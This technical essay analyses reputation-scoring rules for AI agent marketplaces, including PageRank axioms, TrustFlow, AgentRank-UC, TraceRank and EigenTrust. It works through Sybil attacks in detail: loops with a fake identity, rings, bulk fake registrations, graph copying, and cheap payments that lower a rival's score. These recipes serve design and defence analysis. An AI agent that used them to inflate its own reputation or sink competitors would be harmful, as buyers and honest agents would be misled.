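Node Redirect gives some protection against duplicates. In the example with s, h and v, suppose s makes each of its two reports twice, which changes no score. Agent v then opens a second identity, v2, which also reports on h, and one of s's two reports on v goes to v2 instead. Agents v and v2 score 0.2125 each, together matching v's old 0.425, and h stays at 0.786. Splitting into identical copies in this way doesn't increase the agent's combined score, give any copy a higher score than the original, or change anyone else's score.

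This holds only if the copies also divide the original's starting trust, because merging adds the two amounts. If the system gives every new identity its own starting trust, each copy brings in extra trust.

Node Redirect also requires the copies to make identical reports. If v reports only on v2 and v2 only on v, their lists differ and the axiom does not apply. If each reports on both v and v2, the lists match, and merging them produces a single agent that praises itself. Node Redirect does not limit how much an agent gains from self-praise, and under PageRank the gain is large. The agent with a starting trust of 1 that reported only on itself scored 6.67. ERC-8004's ban on rating one's own agent would stop the merged agent from praising itself, but it would not stop two identities registered to different addresses from praising each other.

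A designer might still reject Node Redirect to reward corroboration. Under the axiom, two customers who make the same reports can merge into one without changing the provider's score, so the second customer adds only its own trust. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach in a system called Cairn, which weights each rating by the strength of its evidence, such as direct use or inspection, and ignores the rater's own reputation. A single worst-possible rating lowers an unrated agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458, so a confidently low score requires several ratings.

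In their simulations, agents that gave every peer the lowest rating caused almost no false alarms while they were a minority, but as they approached half the population, nearly every honest agent was wrongly flagged. When identities are almost free, an attacker can create enough of them to form a majority, so a rule that counts witnesses needs some other limit on the number of identities.

### Bystanders and newcomers

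The other three axioms are easier to accept. Node Deletion keeps idle registrations from affecting anyone else, which matters because most registrations are idle. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one live service address. If scores had to add up to 1 and every identity got an equal share of starting trust, bulk registration could push working agents' scores below a buyer's fixed threshold. The axiom is unsuitable only when scores are meant to be shares of a fixed sum, such as a pool of rewards.

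Edge Deletion prevents an agent from raising its own score by praising others, unless a chain of reports leads back to it. This conflicts with a proposal in *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) to encourage reporting by giving agents that report consistently a slightly higher rank than equally competent agents that do not. The paper also suggests rewarding them with lower platform fees, which would encourage reporting without changing the score.

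Under Baseline, a newcomer gets exactly the starting trust the designer assigned to it. The score alone does not show whether an agent earned it or started with it. Cairn publishes a confidence level next to each score, so an unrated agent appears as 0.5 with zero confidence. A designer can add a confidence level to PageRank scores without giving up Baseline.

### What a plain arrow leaves out

Besides its tags, an ERC-8004 feedback record can carry a negative value, a flag for withdrawn feedback and, in the linked file, a date. The arrows in Was and Skibski's graphs carry none of this, so a designer has to discard or process it before computing scores.

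*Negative reports* are the hardest to accommodate. The uniqueness proof relies on scores never being negative, so the theorem does not cover rules that let complaints push a score below zero. Complaints also let an agent use fake identities to lower a rival's score, not just to raise its own.

*Trust by topic* is compatible with all six axioms within each topic if the designer builds a separate report graph for each topic and runs PageRank on each one. But an agent with an excellent record in medicine has no influence in the law graph until an agent trusted in that graph reports on it, even if the question is about medical negligence.

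A designer can handle the *age of reports* by deleting everything older than a chosen date and applying the axioms to the rest. The usual alternative is to let each report lose weight with time, as Shi and Joo do with payments, but this doesn't always reduce the influence of old reports. AgentRank-UC, the scoring rule in *Internet 3.0*, uses fading weights, then rescales each agent's weights to add up to 1. If a caller stopped reporting a year ago, all its weights have since shrunk by the same factor, and the rescaling cancels that factor. An idle caller's old endorsements therefore never lose influence in AgentRank-UC's record of who calls whom. The same is true of any rule that satisfies Edge Multiplication for weighted reports, because only the proportions between an agent's weights count. Cairn doesn't rescale in this way, and without new ratings its scores drift back towards 0.5, with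 a half-life of three days.

Fading also doesn't address a sudden change in the agent itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that EigenTrust and similar rules assume fairly stable identities, but an owner can replace an agent's code and keep its name and reputation.

### Two designs that use more information

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) replaces each agent's single score with a vector. The vector's direction represents the agent's expertise, and its length represents how much trust the agent has accumulated. Each report also has a vector, computed from the text of the interaction. A report transfers more trust the more closely its topic matches the reporter's expertise, so a finance agent's praise for a medical agent's diagnosis transfers little.

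TrustFlow satisfies Edge Multiplication because each agent's report weights add up to 1. It violates Edge Swap because a finance agent and a medical agent with equally long vectors transfer different amounts through the same medical report. A further discount on reports between agents that share a wallet or an access key, meant to limit the influence of copies run by one owner, also violates Edge Swap. TrustFlow can also handle complaints by subtracting β times the trust behind them. The calculation is guaranteed to converge if a(1 + β) is below 1, and Seliuchenko's values of a = 0.85 and β = 0.15 give 0.9775.

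AgentRank-UC works with two graphs. Callers report how often they used each agent and how well it did, including success, quality, delay, cost and risk. One PageRank-style calculation on the call counts gives each agent a usage score x, and another on the results gives it a competence score y. The final score is proportional to

x^p · y^(1 − p),

where p, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of usage. An agent that is popular but poor, or excellent but unknown, scores lower than one that is fairly good on both counts.

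This rule breaks Node Deletion because its scores and its starting trust each add up to 1. It also breaks Edge Swap because agents with the same final score can have different influence. For example, with p = 1/2, an agent with x = 0.04 and y = 0.01 has the same final score as one with x = y = 0.02, but it passes on twice as much in the usage graph.

Edge Multiplication holds for usage but not for competence, because AgentRank-UC treats success rates cautiously when there are few observations. Suppose a caller reports one successful call to A and two calls to B, one of them successful. If only success counts and both smoothing constants are 1, A gets 44% of the caller's competence weight. If the caller repeats the entire record ten times, A's share rises to 64%. This departure from the axiom is reasonable, since ten successes out of ten are better evidence than one out of one.

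Both designs also break Node Redirect, but splitting an agent has opposite effects on its owner's total reputation. In TrustFlow, suppose one identity has a vector of length 0.3 in medicine and another has a vector of length 0.4 in law, at right angles to the first. The lengths add up to 0.7, but merging the identities gives a vector of length 0.5, so an owner gains reputation by running separate specialists. In AgentRank-UC with p = 1/2, suppose one identity has x = 0.04 and y = 0.01 and another has these values reversed. Each has a product term of 0.02, for a total of 0.04, while a merged agent would have 0.05. Splitting therefore loses reputation here, unless the starting trust from each new identity makes up for it.

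### What their Sybil tests measured

Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 agents in eight fields, using ten search queries. Without an attack, 78% of the top-five results came from the right field. That share stayed at 78% when two finance agents boosted each other and flooded five well-connected agents with reports. It fell to 74% when two medical agents did much the same within their own field, and rose to 80% when five finance agents formed a ring.

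This measure can miss a successful attack because an attacker that climbs into the top five for its own field counts as a correct result. The ring's apparent improvement is a warning sign. Two malicious agents ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50 despite making 148 reports, which is more informative but covers only one pair.

Two of Seliuchenko's arguments for Sybil resistance are also weaker than they appear. He estimates that an attacker needs about ten reports without readable content to match one backed by a payment, because the first kind has a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 3. But each agent's weights are rescaled to add up to 1, so the payment bonus only affects how an agent divides its trust among its own reports. An agent whose reports all carry the bonus passes on no more trust than an agent whose reports all lack it. He also gives a ceiling on the total reputation of a group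 of fake agents, but the formula omits trust that flows in from outside the group, so it is valid only if no outsider has reported on any member.

For AgentRank-UC, Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that a colluding group's share of the total score stays below 1 if collusion does not change the competence graph. This limit is weak. With 100 agents, equal starting trust, a = 0.85 and p = 1/2, their bound would allow ten colluders with a tenth of the competence score to take up to 89% of the total. The condition is also doubtful, because callers supply the competence data and colluding callers can report successes that never happened. Krishanamachari and Rajesh recognise this threat and propose signed reports, penalties and random audits of 1–5% of caller–agent–task combinations.

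They also simulated a clique of 5 to 10 agents that preferred to call one another, over 36 rounds and three types of task. The ranges below cover all three types.

| Ranking method | Clique's share of total score | Average competence of the top ten agents outside the clique |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 0.14–0.17 | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.11–0.12 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 0.08–0.09 | 0.82–0.86 |
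| Observed success rate | 0.06–0.07 | 0.87–0.88 |

AgentRank-UC reduced the clique's share by roughly a fifth to a third compared with usage alone, but ranking by competence alone did better. The simulation also made the attack easy to resist. The clique's members were slower and riskier than average by design, which the competence score penalises, and although they inflated the number of calls, the simulation recorded their successes and failures truthfully. The results have no error bars and don't show how the clique's share grows as it adds identities, which matters when an owner can create them easily.

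### A formula that rewards the rater

Balija, Singal and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Fabric*, propose a variant of PageRank for a network of agents and state that it improves robustness to Sybil attacks, but they do not test this. They write the rule as

T = α · W · T + (1 − α) · e,

where T lists the scores, e lists the base trust, and the entry w(i, j) of the matrix W is the trust that agent i places in agent j. Each row of W adds up to 1. For a single agent i, the formula becomes

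T(i) = α · (sum over j of w(i, j) · T(j)) + (1 − α) · e(i).

As printed, the equation sums over the agents that i rates instead of those that rate i, so trust passes backwards, from the rated agent to the rater. An agent can therefore raise its score by praising whoever ranks highest. If the top agent has a score of 1 and α is 0.85, a newcomer with no base trust gets 0.85 by placing all its trust in that agent, although nobody has reported on the newcomer. A thousand fake identities could do the same at once. The equation therefore violates Edge Deletion, since the newcomer's score depends on its own report even though no chain of reports leads back to it.

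If every agent has the same base trust, each agent's score is a weighted average of equal numbers, so all agents get the same score whatever the reports are.

The error is probably in the notation. The simpler score before this formula has the same problem. Balija and colleagues describe it as an average of incoming trust, but the printed expression averages the trust an agent gives to others. Replacing W with its transpose, which swaps rows and columns, makes trust flow from rater to rated and turns the propagation formula into ordinary PageRank with starting trust (1 − α) · e. The corrected rule satisfies the six axioms once it also allows agents that make no reports, and it is vulnerable to the same Sybil attacks as PageRank.

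## How fake identities raise a PageRank score, and by how much

In PageRank with seeds, praise from newcomers doesn't raise anyone's score because newcomers have no trust to pass on. But an attacker that has earned some trust can send it to a fake identity, which sends most of it back, and PageRank counts the returned trust a second time.

### The loop attack

Take the seeded version of the example, where only s has starting trust, v scores 0.425 and h scores 0.786. Agent v withdraws its report on h and creates an identity x with no starting trust. Then v reports on x, and x reports on v. Their PageRank equations are

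PR(x) = a · PR(v)

PR(v) = 0.425 + a · PR(x).

Substituting the first into the second gives PR(v) = 0.425 + a² · PR(v), so

PR(v) = 0.425/(1 − a²) = 0.425/0.2775 = 1.53.

The fake identity scores 1.30. Agent h has only the report from s left and falls to 0.425. Agent v rises from last of the three to first, with x second. The seed still scores 1, which is now below both. The score is therefore neither value-Sybil-proof nor rank-Sybil-proof, and the attack takes v well past the hiring threshold of 0.5.

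The extra score comes from the random walk returning to v, not from any new endorsement by an honest agent. Before the attack, a walk that reached v either stopped or moved on to h and never returned. Now it continues to x with probability 0.85 and from x back to v with probability 0.85, so it makes a second visit with probability 0.7225, a third with probability 0.522, and so on. A walk that reaches v now visits it 3.60 times on average.

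Agent v can keep its report on h for appearances and still score 1.22 if it makes nine reports on x for each one on h. Agent h then scores 0.53. Edge Multiplication doesn't prevent this, because v is changing the proportions of its reports.

The partner can also be a real agent. Suppose two agents with different owners each receive 0.425 from honest reports. If they report only on each other, each scores 0.425/(1 − a) = 2.83. A real accomplice raises the score more than a fake identity does because it also receives trust from honest reports. A registry that verified every owner would not stop this attack, since both agents have real owners.

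### Why one fake identity is enough

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, separate the part of a PageRank score that an agent controls from the part that it doesn't. In their version the walk restarts instead of stopping, but the same split works here:

PR(v) = A / (1 − r).

A is the trust that reaches v for the first time, which equals the total starting trust multiplied by the probability that a walk ever visits v. The quantity r is the probability that a walk at v returns there before it stops.

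Agent v's own reports cannot change A, because they affect a walk only after it has reached v. Fake identities cannot change A either if they have no starting trust and no honest agent has reported on them, because a walk can then reach them only through v. In the example, A is 0.425 both before and after the attack.

Agent v does control r. If agents cannot report on themselves, a return takes at least two steps, and the walk continues at each step with probability at most a, so r cannot exceed a². A loop with one fake identity already reaches a², so adding a thousand more fake identities would leave v's score at 1.53.

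Honest reports on v help it at least as much as honest reports on its fake identities would. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, points out that a walk entering through a fake identity may end before it reaches v, so an attacker that wants to raise its main score should collect all the honest reports on v.

Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, prove that an agent can raise its personalised PageRank score the most by dropping every report on others, adding one fake identity and forming a loop with it. They trace the result to Bianchini and colleagues and to Cheng and Friedman. Hopcroft and Sheldon, citing Cheng and Friedman's *Manipulability of PageRank under Sybil Strategies* (2006), report that a loop with one partner often multiplies a PageRank score by 3 to 4 at typical settings.

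The formula agrees with that range. With a = 0.85, the score of an agent v rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a²), or 3.60, if no walk from v returned to it before it added fake identities. If a fifth of those walks already returned through honest agents, the factor is 0.8/0.2775, or 2.88. With a = 0.9 the maximum factor is 5.26, so "3 to 4" depends on the usual choice of 0.85.

The limit of one useful fake identity depends on the ban on self-reports. Was and Skibski allow an agent to report on itself, and in their graphs v could reach 0.425/(1 − a) = 2.83 with a single self-report and no fake identity. Banning self-reports reduces the largest gain from 6.67 times to 3.60 times. An attacker can use a fake identity to get around the ban, but each trip then includes one extra step of decay.

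A buyer can work backwards from an agent's score to the minimum trust that must have reached the agent for the first time. If a = 0.85 and agents cannot report on themselves, that minimum for a score of 0.5 is 0.5 · 0.2775 = 0.139. The rest may be trust that returned through a loop. Raising the hiring threshold to allow for this would keep out attackers with little honest support, but it would also keep out honest agents that have no loop, giving them a reason to form one.

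### A ceiling on the group total

An attacker paid in proportion to score cares about the sum over all its identities. Let S be that sum and B the group's total starting trust. Let I be the inflow, meaning the trust that honest agents direct to the group before decay: for each of their reports on a member, the reporter's score divided by its number of reports. Adding up the PageRank equations of all the members gives

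S = a · I + a · (trust the members pass to one another) + B.

The members have only S to pass on, so they cannot pass more than S to one another. Hence S ≤ a · I + a · S + B, and

S ≤ (a · I + B)/(1 − a).

In the example, s directs half its score to v, so I = 0.5 and B = 0. The ceiling is 0.425/0.15 = 2.83, which equals the loop's total score of 1.53 for v plus 1.30 for x. A group reaches the ceiling whenever every member makes at least one report and none reports on an outsider.

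The number of identities does not appear in the formula and affects only how the group divides the total. Suppose v forms a ring with nine fake identities, in which each reports on the next and the last reports on v. Agent v scores only 0.529, and the others range from 0.45 down to 0.12, but the ten together still have 2.83. An attacker who collects rewards in proportion to score therefore earns as much from the ring as from the pair. No two agents in the ring report on each other, so a check for mutual praise would miss it.

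The group cannot exceed this limit by sending trust to honest agents to get more back. Counting from its first visit to the group, a walk makes at most 1/(1 − a) visits on average to all agents, inside and outside the group. With a = 0.85 that is 6.67, so the group can never have more than 6.67 times the trust that started there or first reached it from outside.

However, limiting an attacker's score does not limit what the attacker can gain from it. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, distinguish the reputation an attack yields from the work that other agents then do for the attacker. They observe that personalised PageRank trivially passes their test for reputation, because its scores (in the rescaled version they use) cannot exceed 1, but fails their test for work. Their example is the loop with one fake identity. If every agent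 works for whoever ranks highest, v receives all the work after the attack, and the size of its lead over the seed, here 0.5, makes no difference.

### When every identity starts with trust

The ceiling includes B, the group's own starting trust. Fake identities leave B unchanged if new identities start with no trust, but if each one starts with some, the attacker can make B as large as it likes by adding more.

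Give every identity in the example a starting trust of 1. Before any attack, s scores 1, v 1.425 and h 2.636. Agent v now drops its report on h and creates 100 fake identities, each of which exchanges reports with v. The fake identities start with 100 between them and pass 85 of it to v. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* describes this part of the attack, in which many new identities all link to the attacker, as the standard weakness of the original PageRank. On its own it would take v to 86.4. The loop then multiplies that by 3.60:

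PR(v) = (1.425 + 85)/0.2775 = 311.

Each additional fake identity adds 0.85/0.2775 = 3.06 to v's score, so the score can grow without limit. Liu and colleagues find that the best attack on this kind of PageRank score uses as many fake identities as possible. The table compares the two ways of assigning starting trust. In it, v always drops its report on h and exchanges reports with every fake identity.

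| Fake identities | v's score, s as only seed | Group total, s as only seed | v's score, trust 1 for all | Group total, trust 1 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.83 | 8.20 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 2.83 | 35.8 | 76.2 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 2.83 | 311 | 676 |
| 1,000 | 1.53 | 2.83 | 3,068 | 6,676 |

In the original PageRank, the starting trust of all pages adds up to 1, so scores cannot grow without limit, and the attacker gains by taking trust from everyone else. If every identity gets an equal share, the attacker v and its 100 fake identities hold 98% of the starting trust. Adding the fakes raises v's score from 0.475 to 3.02 and lowers h's from 0.879 to 0.014.

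Hopcroft and Sheldon note that the web already has so many pages that an attacker needs many new ones to have much effect. Agent registries are smaller. The bulk registrations that Xiong and colleagues found made up nearly half of Ethereum's agents. If every agent had received an equal share of the starting trust, a single owner with that many identities would have held nearly half of it.

Giving each newcomer only a little starting trust doesn't solve the problem. If each gets 0.01, every fake identity adds 0.03 to v's score, and the attacker needs a hundred times as many. Hopcroft and Sheldon recommend limiting the total trust that new identities receive, which does help. If newcomers share a fixed budget of 0.1, an attacker that captures all of it gains at most 0.306 from it. But honest newcomers depend on the same budget, and an attacker with enough identities can leave them almost nothing.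 The limit also doesn't affect the loop, because x needs no starting trust.

All of these versions satisfy the six axioms if the designer supplies starting trust as an input and does not recalculate it when an idle agent joins. The uniqueness theorem covers both the market where 1,000 fake identities raise v to 1.53 and the market where they raise it to 3,068.

### Adding Sybil-proofness to the six axioms

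Even the bounded version is not Sybil-proof in Cheng and Friedman's sense, and no choice of starting trust can make it so as long as reports affect scores. Any rule that satisfies the six axioms and is value-Sybil-proof must have a decay factor of 0.

The proof takes a few lines:

1. By the uniqueness theorem, the rule is PageRank with some decay factor a, where 0 ≤ a < 1.
2. Let s have a starting trust of 1 and make one report, on v, which has no starting trust and makes no reports. Then v scores a.
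3. Let v create x, with no starting trust, and let v and x report on each other. Now v scores a/(1 − a²).
4. Value-Sybil-proofness requires a/(1 − a²) ≤ a. If a were positive, 1 − a² would lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the left side would be larger than the right. So a = 0.

That leaves only the rule that ignores every report, which is value-Sybil-proof as long as no new identity receives more starting trust than its creator has.

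Rank-Sybil-proofness also rules out a positive a. If the graph in step 2 includes a bystander with no reports and a starting trust between a and a/(1 − a²), the bystander ranks above v before the attack and below v afterwards. If Monotonicity is required too, no rule satisfies the whole list, because Monotonicity excludes a = 0.

The argument needs only one fake identity, which can start with no trust. It applies only to rules that satisfy all six axioms, while general impossibility theorems cover more rules. It therefore doesn't rule out a rule that counts only a walk's first visit to v. Such a rule would not reward the loop, but it isn't PageRank and so must violate at least one of the axioms.

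A designer who wants to keep the axioms can limit the gain from fake identities instead of ruling it out. The decay factor sets that limit if agents cannot report on themselves and new identities start with no trust.

| Decay factor a | Largest multiple of v's own score | Largest group total, as a multiple of v's score | Trust left after a chain of three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.43 | 3% |
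| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 3.33 | 34% |
| 0.85 | 3.60 | 6.67 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10.00 | 73% |

At a = 0.3 the loop adds at most 10% to v's score, which may be tolerable where buyers use a threshold. But an agent three reports away from a seed receives at most 3% of the seed's trust. Trust therefore hardly spreads beyond the agents that seeds have dealt with directly, and markets need propagation because most buyers and sellers are more than one report apart.

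### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

Designers used seeds against fake identities long before agent markets existed. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed giving each member of a file-sharing network one global trust value based on its history of uploads. They wanted to reduce downloads of fake files, which spread easily among anonymous users.

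In EigenTrust, as Traupman describes it, each user rates another by subtracting the number of unsatisfactory dealings from the number of satisfactory ones. Negative results become 0, and the rest are rescaled to add up to 1. Someone with results of 8, 2 and −3 for three partners therefore gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A PageRank calculation then combines everyone's weights. Its walks start only at users that the system's managers consider trustworthy. These pre-trusted peers are called seeds in the example.

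Traupman disputes the claim that this makes EigenTrust resistant to collusion and fake identities. He simulated a marketplace and averaged the results for 100 attackers, ten in each of ten runs. Exchanging positive feedback with a single fake identity measurably raised an attacker's score, and 50 fake identities more than doubled it. The percentage gain was about the same for attackers inside and outside the pre-trusted set.

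Fifty fake identities probably did better than one because these attackers also had positive feedback on real trading partners, which led some walks away. If an attacker has made m reports on others and exchanges one report with each of N fake identities, a walk returns through them with probability a² · N/(N + m). This approaches a² only when N is much larger than m. In the running example, if v keeps its one report on h, a single fake identity brings v's score to 0.665 and 50 bring it to 1.46. An attacker needs only one fake identity if it can withdraw its honest reports or outweigh them by praising that identity repeatedly.

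Traupman also tested dead-end fake identities, which receive reports from the attacker but make none. These lowered the attacker's own score, but the attacker can still use each one's reputation to commit a single fraud and then abandon it. A pre-trusted attacker lost only about 5% of its main score to these identities, and they had on average nine times the reputation of those created by attackers who were not pre-trusted.

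### TraceRank

TraceRank, which Shi and Joo designed for services that agents pay through x402, applies the idea of seeds to a current agent market. Its seed scores are the starting trust that addresses get from outside evidence. A payment counts for

ln(1 + value in dollars) · e^(−λ · age in days),

where λ sets how fast old payments fade. To show what seeds achieve, Shi and Joo compare two imaginary services. The first promises a giveaway and collects $10,000 from 10,000 fresh wallets. The second sells background checks and collects $5,000 from 50 established traders and protocols. The first wins on the number of payments and on volume. Under TraceRank it scores 0 if none of its payers has any reputation, however many wallets it adds.

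That much holds for any seeded PageRank. But TraceRank departs from PageRank in how it divides trust, and the ceiling on the group total does not carry over. PageRank divides a report's weight by everything the *reporter* has given out. TraceRank divides a payment's weight by everything the *recipient* has taken in. The result is

score(i) = seed(i) + a · (weighted average of the scores of i's payers).

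Because a payer doesn't have to divide its score among the services it pays, it can endorse more of them without weakening any endorsement. In the example, v would score 0.85 instead of 0.425, since s is its only payer. If v then pays 1,000 new wallets that nobody else has paid, each of them scores 0.7225, for a total of 722.5. None of the wallets needs a seed score, and paying them doesn't lower v's score.

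With averaging, the loop lowers the score of an agent that has no seed score. If half of the payments to v, by weight, come from x, v's score falls from 0.85 to 0.665, because x has a lower score than s. The loop still raises the score of an agent that has a seed score and whose payers have little reputation. An agent with a seed score of 1 and payers that score 0 can approach a score of 3.60 by making the payments from its fake identity outweigh the rest.

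Averaging also lets an attacker lower a rival's score. Suppose a service's only customer has a score of 1 and has paid it $100 today. The service's score is 0.85. The attacker then pays the service $1 from each of seven new wallets. Because of the logarithm, the seven small payments together have slightly more weight than the large one, and the service's score drops to 0.41. The attack costs $7, which goes to the service.

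A service whose only customer has a score of 1 gets a score of 0.85, even if that customer paid just once and only one cent. A service with a thousand such customers gets the same score. A fraudster therefore gains more by opening a new service and attracting one reputable buyer than by paying for 10,000 wallets.

Shi and Joo have not published a test of TraceRank against attacks. Dividing each payment by the payer's total outgoing flow would turn TraceRank into a weighted PageRank and restore the ceiling, but it would also let agents without a seed score gain from the loop again.

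### The price of seeds

The first drawback of using seeds is that it hurts honest newcomers. A good new provider has a score of 0, like every fake identity, until an agent with a positive score reports on it. Buyers who choose by score have no reason to be the first to buy from it. A market can set aside some trial business for unrated agents, but attackers will use fake identities to apply for that too.

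The seeds also gain a great deal of power. In the example, all trust originates with s. If s withdraws its report on v, v's score falls from 0.425 to 0. If s drops both its reports and forms a loop with a fake identity, its score rises from 1 to 3.60, and the scores of h and v fall to 0. Traupman calls the power of EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers "an invitation for corruption," and whoever appoints them has even more power.

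Choosing seeds by hand is also slow. *Topical TrustRank* reports that TrustRank, a seeded version of PageRank for fighting web spam, used 178 seed sites chosen through an extremely rigorous process from a crawl covering 31 million sites. Shi and Joo argue that such manual lists don't work well where participants use pseudonyms.

Adding seeds reduces the influence of each one, but every extra seed gives attackers another target. Making every user a seed returns to the case of equal starting trust, and Traupman notes that this makes a new and trivial attack possible.

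TraceRank is meant to avoid privileged curators by calculating seed scores from data such as trading results, social networks and contributions to software projects. Someone still has to choose the data and decide how much each kind counts. Shi and Joo also list ERC-8004 attestations as a possible source. If cheap ERC-8004 feedback could give a fake identity a positive seed score, attackers could buy starting trust. In a PageRank calculation, each unit of seed score bought for a fake identity would raise v's score by up to 3.06, so v's maximum score would rise with the attacker's budget.

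With personalised scores, no central authority has to appoint seeds, because each agent is the seed of its own calculation. But an agent that has made no reports sees a score of 0 for everyone but itself, so the newcomer problem extends to buyers. The loop also still works. It changes only what happens to a walk after the walk reaches v, so it multiplies v's score by the same factor for every honest agent whose calculation already gave v some trust.

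## Why treating all identities alike rules out Sybil-proofness

The loop raises a PageRank score because returning trust counts again, but rules with other formulas can be vulnerable too. A scoring rule is *symmetric* if scores don't depend on agents' names, so two agents who trade places in the report graph also trade scores. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, whatever its formula, apart from trivial rules that never rank one agent above another. A simple count of the reports each agent receives is symmetric, and so is PageRank when every agent has the same starting trust.

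### Copying the whole graph

Suppose a symmetric rule ranks agent h above agent v in some report graph. The proof lets v copy everything:

1. Agent v creates a double for every agent in the graph, including itself.
2. The doubles report on one another exactly as the originals do, and no report connects the two halves.
3. If every agent traded names with its double, the graph would stay the same. A symmetric rule must therefore give h and its double, h′, equal scores.

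Since v controls h′, it owns an identity with the same rank as h. The highest-scoring agent in the enlarged graph either is a double or has a double with the same score. So under a symmetric rule, even the agent with the worst record can own an identity that is at least tied for first place.

In the earlier example where everyone starts with a trust of 1, v scored 1.425 and h scored 2.636. If v creates three fake identities that copy s, h and v, the copy of h also scores 2.636. A fourth fake identity that reports on this copy raises its score to 3.486, above h's.

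The attacker has to know the whole graph, which a public ledger reveals, and create one fake identity for each agent. Bulk registrations on Ethereum have already reached about that scale.

### What the theorem rules out

Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), state the theorem for rank-Sybil-proofness. Short statements of the result, such as the one in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), do not specify the kind of Sybil-proofness. Loiseau also gives a stronger version, in which symmetric rules fail even if the attacker may add only one identity. His main source is the textbook that contains the chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011).

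Copying guarantees only a tie, so the theorem needs a strict form of rank-Sybil-proofness, in which an attack succeeds once a fake identity ties with an agent that ranked above the attacker. The definition given earlier requires the identity to overtake that agent, and some symmetric rules satisfy it. One of them gives a score of 1 to every agent that makes at least one report and 0 to the rest. An attacker can raise its own score to 1 but cannot stop others from reporting, so it never overtakes an agent that ranked above it. This rule is useless to buyers, however. Under more sensible rules, one extra report on the double will usually break the tie, as it did in the example.

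Symmetry alone does not rule out value-Sybil-proofness. Suppose that in a graph with n agents each agent scores 2^(−n), or twice that if another agent has reported on it. Every fake identity halves all the scores, so an attacker can at best regain its original score. But this rule violates Node Deletion, and anyone could lower every score in the market by registering idle agents. If a symmetric rule also satisfies Locality, an unconnected copy of the graph has the same scores as the original. Then h′, the copy of h, gets h's old score, which is higher than v's, so the rule is not value-Sybil-proof either.

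Cheng and Friedman require that no agent be able to improve its rank at all by creating Sybils. Hopcroft and Sheldon consider this requirement very strong and prefer to limit the damage Sybils can do. But under a symmetric rule, an agent with unlimited identities can tie for first place, so the limit has to come from restricting identities or treating them unequally.

Seeding treats identities unequally. If only s has starting trust, v's copy of the graph contains no trust, and every double scores 0. PageRank scores still don't depend on names, but v cannot copy starting trust. Personalised scores work the same way, with the viewer as the only seed. Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric rules, based on paths and flows, are Sybil-proof. But asymmetry alone is not enough, because the loop attack succeeds against seeded PageRank.

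### Personalised scores for work done

Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, proved a separate impossibility theorem for personalised scores. They studied networks whose members work for one another without payment, as in file sharing. AI agents that lent each other idle computing time would be similar. Each agent uses its own records and other agents' reports to compute its own scores for the others. A score approximates the work an agent has done for others minus the work it has received. When several agents ask the same agent for work, it uses their scores to choose which one to help.

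Fake identities are more dangerous in a work network than in web search. A spammer who creates fake pages usually wants to promote one real page and does not care how the fakes rank. But a fake identity with a good score in a work network is valuable in itself, because it can collect work without lowering its creator's score. The attacker therefore aims more for a high total score across the group of identities than for a high score for one of them.

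The theorem has four premises. Let s be the viewer, v the attacker and k a stranger to s.

- *Independence of disconnected agents* is Node Deletion for personalised scores.
- *Symmetry* here means that agents other than the viewer trade scores if they trade places. The viewer keeps its special position, so this is not the symmetry of Cheng and Friedman's theorem.
- *Single-report responsiveness* requires that in at least one graph, a single positive report by v, whom s knows, lifts k above the default score for unknown agents.
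- *Misreport-proofness* means that a false report never raises the score of the agent that makes it and never lowers anyone else's.

Seuken and Parkes call an attack *strongly beneficial* if it yields work at no cost, or if the ratio of work gained to work invested grows without limit as the attacker repeats it. An attack is *weakly beneficial* if it yields work at some cost and this ratio stays below a constant. They prove that every rule with the four properties allows a strongly beneficial attack:

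1. Start from a graph in which single-report responsiveness applies. Agent v has dealt with s, and no chain of dealings connects s and k.
2. Agent v creates a fake identity x. Since x is isolated, no score changes, and s knows as little about x as about k.
3. Imagine that k does c units of work for v and that v reports this truthfully. Assume that k's score rises far enough for s to choose k.
4. Now put x in k's place. Agent v falsely reports that x did c units of work for it. To s, this case differs from the honest one only in a name, so x gets the score that k would have had, and s works for x.

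In the honest case, hiding k's work would be a misreport, so misreport-proofness ensures that v cannot gain by it. Reporting k's work therefore does not hurt v. Since s cannot tell the two cases apart, falsely reporting on x does not hurt v either.

In their illustration, v has done ten units of work for the viewer, s, and received ten in return. v then creates several fake identities and claims that each has done ten units of work for v. s starts serving the fakes, and when one has used up its score, v creates another.

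Personalised PageRank with a positive decay factor has the first three properties but not the fourth, since v could lower h's score by withdrawing its report. The theorem therefore does not cover PageRank. This is easy to miss because Stannat and colleagues omit misreport-proofness when they restate the theorem in their critique.

### Whether the attack is free

Stannat and colleagues object that v had to work for s before s would believe v's reports. If that work is counted against the attack's gain, the construction no longer shows a gain without work. It uses one fake identity, which consumes a finite amount of work, so the attack is weakly beneficial at best. They add that Seuken and Parkes agreed with them in correspondence.

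Repeating the attack with fresh identities would make the ratio grow, but the four premises do not guarantee that a second fake identity will do as well as the first. For example, a rule could let v vouch for one newcomer and then ignore v's later reports.

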